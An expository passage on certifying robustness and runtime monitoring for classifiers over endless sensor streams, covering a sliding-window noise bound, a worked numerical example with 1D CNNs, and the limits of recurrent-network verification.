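A patient monitor or a vibration sensor may run for years, unlike a crystal scan, which ends after a known number of steps. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate Networks* (2026) notes that a live monitor has only the values up to now, so it cannot yet compute the final measure of a formula that looks ahead. It may have to wait for the whole horizon, but it can sometimes decide earlier by letting every future probability range from 0 to 1 and evaluating the formula on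 those ranges. Baird and colleagues describe an earlier monitoring algorithm that reports a verdict as soon as the range for ρ excludes zero. If a requirement must "always" hold, with no end time, a monitor can detect a violation but can never confirm that the requirement holds.

A statistical guarantee does exist for endless streams, although it concerns averages instead of patterns. Kumar, Sadasiyan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each item of the stream and classify each window once, without a vote. If disturbances have an average size of at most ε per item, the average accuracy can fall by at most

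w · erf( ε / (2√2·σ) )

where w is the number of items in a window and erf is the Gauss error function. The error-function term limits how much one disturbed item can change the expected result for one window, and each item appears in at most w windows. The length of the stream does not enter the formula. An attacker may save up the budget and spend it on a few critical moments, and may even disturb the same reading differently in each window, so this guarantee does not depend on consistency.

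Kumar and colleagues tested 1D CNNs on spoken digits and on human activities recorded by motion sensors. They used long items, each a quarter of a second of audio or 250 time steps of motion data, and the main tests had two items per window. With w = 2, σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, accuracy can drop by at most 20 percentage points, but with ten items per window the limit is 99.5 points, which is useless. If every time step of a 630-step window counted as an item, σ would have to be about 250 times ε for the formula to guarantee anything.

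An average also doesn't show whether errors are consecutive. A drop of 5 points over 1,000 windows allows 50 more wrong windows, which could all fall in a row and cover the only event that matters. Work on recurrent networks does not solve this problem either. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) tightens bounds for networks that read a sequence step by step, but it certifies only one label for the whole sequence.

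In principle, a proof about a bounded stretch of readings can cover an endless stream. A sliding-window classifier performs the same computation at every position, so if a requirement with a horizon of H windows holds for every possible stretch of W + H readings, it holds at all times. But the input set then has to contain everything the sensor might record, not just small disturbances of one known signal. A simple set, such as all signals whose readings stay within the sensor's range, would include many that no machine or patient produces, and few useful requirements would hold for all of them.
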